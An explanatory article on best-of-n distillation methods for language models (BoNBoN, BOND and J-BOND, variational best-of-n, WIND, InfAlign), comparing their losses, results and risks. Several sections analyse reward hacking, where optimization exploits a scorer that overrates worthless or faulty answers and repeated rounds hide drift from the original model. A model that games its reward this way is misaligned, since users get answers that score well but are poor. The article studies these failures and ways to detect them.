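A service that answers a million questions a day with best-of-64 generates 64 million answers and discards 63 million of them. A developer could instead use best-of-n distillation, which trains the model once so that a single answer is about as good as the best of 64. With 20,000 training prompts, the developer would generate 1.28 million answers and also need computation for the training itself. After that, the model generates only one answer per question.

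### A target known up to the score quantile

The model is trained to match the best-of-n distribution. If no two answers tie in score, an answer is n·u^(n−1) times as likely under this distribution as under the reference model, where u is the answer's score quantile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Only u is unknown, and the developer can estimate it by sampling answers to that prompt from the reference model and calculating the share that score no higher.

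Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tested how many draws are needed to estimate the quantiles of answers' scores. With 250 draws per prompt, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated quantiles from those based on 600 draws for any of 5,000 prompts. But the test compares whole score distributions, while best-of-n with a large n depends on the very top. With 200 draws, the estimate of a true quantile of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.007. At n = 100, an answer at that quantile should become 37 times as likely, but an estimate one standard error too low or too high gives 18 or 74 instead.

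### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

The most obvious method is to draw n answers, keep the highest-scoring one and train the model to make such answers more likely. With unlimited data, this reproduces best-of-n exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that the trained model barely improved on the reference model, partly because the method doesn't use the other n − 1 answers.

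Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring answer. It relies on a formula for how much best-of-n changes the odds between the best and the worst answer in a pool. On average, the logarithm of those odds rises by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The target change in the model's log odds is 1 at n = 2 and about 18 at n = 8. The training loss is the squared difference between this target and the actual change, so n alone sets the strength of training.

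A model can lower that loss in a bad way, by making both answers less likely and the worst one much less likely. In the paper's tests, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the first loss, which keeps the winners likely. In tests with n = 8 on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, compared with 88.9% for exact best-of-8. The same reward model ranked the training answers and decided the wins.

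### BOND and variational best-of-n: matching the distribution

Other methods minimize the KL divergence between the trained model and best-of-n, which can be measured in two directions. The backward divergence can be small even if the model misses good answers. For example, if best-of-n returns answers A and B half the time each, a model that always writes A has a backward divergence of only 0.69 nats. The forward divergence is also 0.69 nats for a model that writes A and B a quarter of the time each and junk the other half, so minimizing it can leave the model writing many bad answers.

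Amini and colleagues use only the backward direction. Their loss is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but with log u as the reward. The model maximizes

(n − 1) · (average of log u) − KL divergence from the reference model.

Here n is only a number in a formula, so raising it from 10 to 1,000 requires no extra samples. This removes the extra computation that discourages a very large n in ordinary best-of-n.

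*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two directions in a weighted average. On a summarization task with n = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas training on only one direction left the other divergence higher. The practical version, J-BOND, estimates u very crudely. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the model in training and two from an earlier version of that model. The new answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both, and 0 otherwise. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals log 0.5 as it should.

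J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train its open Gemma 1.1 models.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log u reward resists reward hacking because it encourages the model to avoid bad answers more than to seek top ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.095. But the loss multiplies these gains by n − 1, so at n = 64 the second move still adds 6 nats. The loss's optimum is also exactly best-of-n, so with the earlier reward model whose top 5% of answers were worthless, a perfect imitation of best-of-64 would get 0.035, the same as best-of-64 itself.

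### How close the copies come

Amini and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to measuring true reward. They used a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters for training and selection on summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger one, with 6.9 billion, only to grade the results. At n = 100, best-of-n itself had the highest average grade and the highest win rate at every sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are), and the imitation came closest to it overall. For one post, the grades were 3.1 for the reference model, 4.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 6.8 for the imitation and 9.2 for best-of-100.

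This is the only comparison of an imitation with original best-of-n under a separate grader in the papers that introduced these four methods (BoNBoN, BOND, variational best-of-n and WIND). The evidence is thin because the grader is a larger model from the same family as the scorer, so the two may share errors, and no people rated the summaries. The comparison also uses a single value of n, so we can't tell whether either method had passed the point where its quality peaks. If best-of-100 had, an imitation that doesn't fully match it might be better.

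The rankings among training methods are also uncertain. In a separate test on movie reviews, Amini and colleagues counted the settings that no other training method beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Their own method accounted for 50% of these settings and BoNBoN for 4%. But in the BoNBoN paper, BoNBoN beat every other training method tested.

### Repetition compounds

A developer can repeat the process by training a model to imitate best-of-4, then training another to imitate best-of-4 from that model, and so on. If each imitation is exact, an answer from the first trained model falls below quantile u of the original model's ranked answers with probability u^4. The best of four such answers does so with probability (u^4)^4 = u^16. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model, but use only 20 samples per training prompt.

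| Round | Equivalent to best-of | KL from the previous model (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) | True reward if the top 5% is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.619 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.64 | 4.55 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.64 | 5.93 | 0.000 |

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one measures the same small KL divergence in each of the five rounds. These sum to 3.2 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is 5.93 nats, because KL divergences from successive steps don't add. The reward model also scores each new model's answers above the previous model's 80% of the time, even after true quality has collapsed. Comparing each new model with the original, and grading its answers independently of the reward model, would reveal the problem.

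BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, deliberately compounds best-of-2. It trains a model to imitate best-of-2 of a moving copy of itself, which avoids choosing a large n in advance. With exact imitation, the effective n would double each time the copy changed. In one of their tests the copy changed every 50 training steps, so 500 steps would amount to best-of-1,024. They present it as an advantage that the reward keeps improving without a fixed penalty strength. But the developer still has to decide when to stop training, which is the same problem as choosing n.

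### WIND and the limit of endless rounds

If a model is trained over endless rounds to imitate its own best-of-n answers exactly, with nothing keeping it near the reference model, it approaches giving only the highest-scoring answer it can write. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved that if each round also mixes in some of the reference model, with suitable weights, the model converges to the equilibrium of a game. In this game, two players each try to outscore the other and are penalized, with weight β, for moving away from the reference model.

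WIND trains toward the equilibrium of a simpler game, where the payoff is the win rate instead of its logarithm. At that equilibrium, an answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(W/β) and rescaled, where W is the chance that it beats an answer drawn from the equilibrium itself. If scores are distinct, the top answer becomes β·(e^(1/β) − 1) times as likely, which is about 29 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how much more likely an answer can become, regardless of the number of rounds, but a small change in β changes that limit a lot.

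The WIND team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared it with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another method in which a model competes against itself.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy, round 1 → 3 | MT-Bench chat score (1 to 10), round 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.8% → 77.2% | 7.99 → 8.20 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1% → 76.1% | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4% → 74.9% | 8.03 → 7.91 |

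These tests don't use the training scorer, so they could have revealed a serious loss of quality, but none appeared. The standard error on GSM8K is about 1.2 points, so most of these differences could be noise. SPPO was best on a test of common sense and improved there with every round. The comparison doesn't include best-of-n itself.

### What changes when selection enters the weights

Best-of-n returns only answers sampled from the reference model, and it makes no answer more than n times as likely. A model trained to imitate best-of-n isn't bound by these limits. BoNBoN's contrastive loss, used alone, raised the probability of very long answers that had not been selected. Training also changes how the model responds to prompts outside the training set, for which no scorer compared answers.

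Selection is also easier to undo than training. If n = 64 turns out to be too high, a developer can lower it to 8 the next day. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when people's preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, while a trained model needs retraining. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but loses any later training built on the new ones.

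Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking through weights, selection and prompts. The comparison is a worked example with five possible outputs and no language model. Simple formulas represent the three methods, and the average true reward starts at 0.31. In one case, the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. In the other, it gives the highest score to the most common output, which is worthless.

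| Method, at its strongest setting | True reward, rare outputs overrated | True reward, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Changing the prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With rare errors, best-of-n first improves, reaching 0.68 at n = 8. With the common error, it drops to 0.18 at n = 2. The prompt's limited range of outputs protects best-of-n from the rare errors but hardly at all from the common one. The strongest settings aren't comparable across methods, so the table doesn't rank the methods, and Wahi argues that no general ranking exists. The outcome depends on whether a method can reach the outputs that the scorer overrates.

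He also warns about combining methods, since a prompt can make a fault more common, selection can amplify it, and distillation can then train it into the weights. Running selection on a distilled model can also amplify a fault further. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers has a fault that the scorer ranks first. An exact imitation of best-of-64 shows the fault 0.64% of the time. If the developer then runs best-of-16 on the new model, users see it about 10% of the time, the same rate as with best-of-1,024 on the original model. The factor-n limit still holds, but only relative to the distilled model.

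### Training a model that will face selection

A developer who still plans to use best-of-n after training can train the model to do well under it. Suppose one model gives the same answer to a question every time and is right on 60% of questions. Another varies its answers and has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt at any question. The first model is much better when each gives a single answer. With 16 answers per question and a perfect checker, the first stays at 60% and the second reaches 97%. Training that improves single answers could therefore make best-of-n worse by reducing variety.

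InfAlign addresses this problem by adjusting the training reward to suit the selection rule that the system will use. Inference-aware fine-tuning instead trains the model directly for the expected result of best-of-n.

Such training makes the system depend more on its scorer. If the checker in the example also accepts 20% of wrong answers and the system picks at random among the accepted ones, the varied model is right only about 56% of the time, less often than the consistent model. If a developer later lowers n to 1 to limit overoptimization, the varied model will be right 20% of the time.
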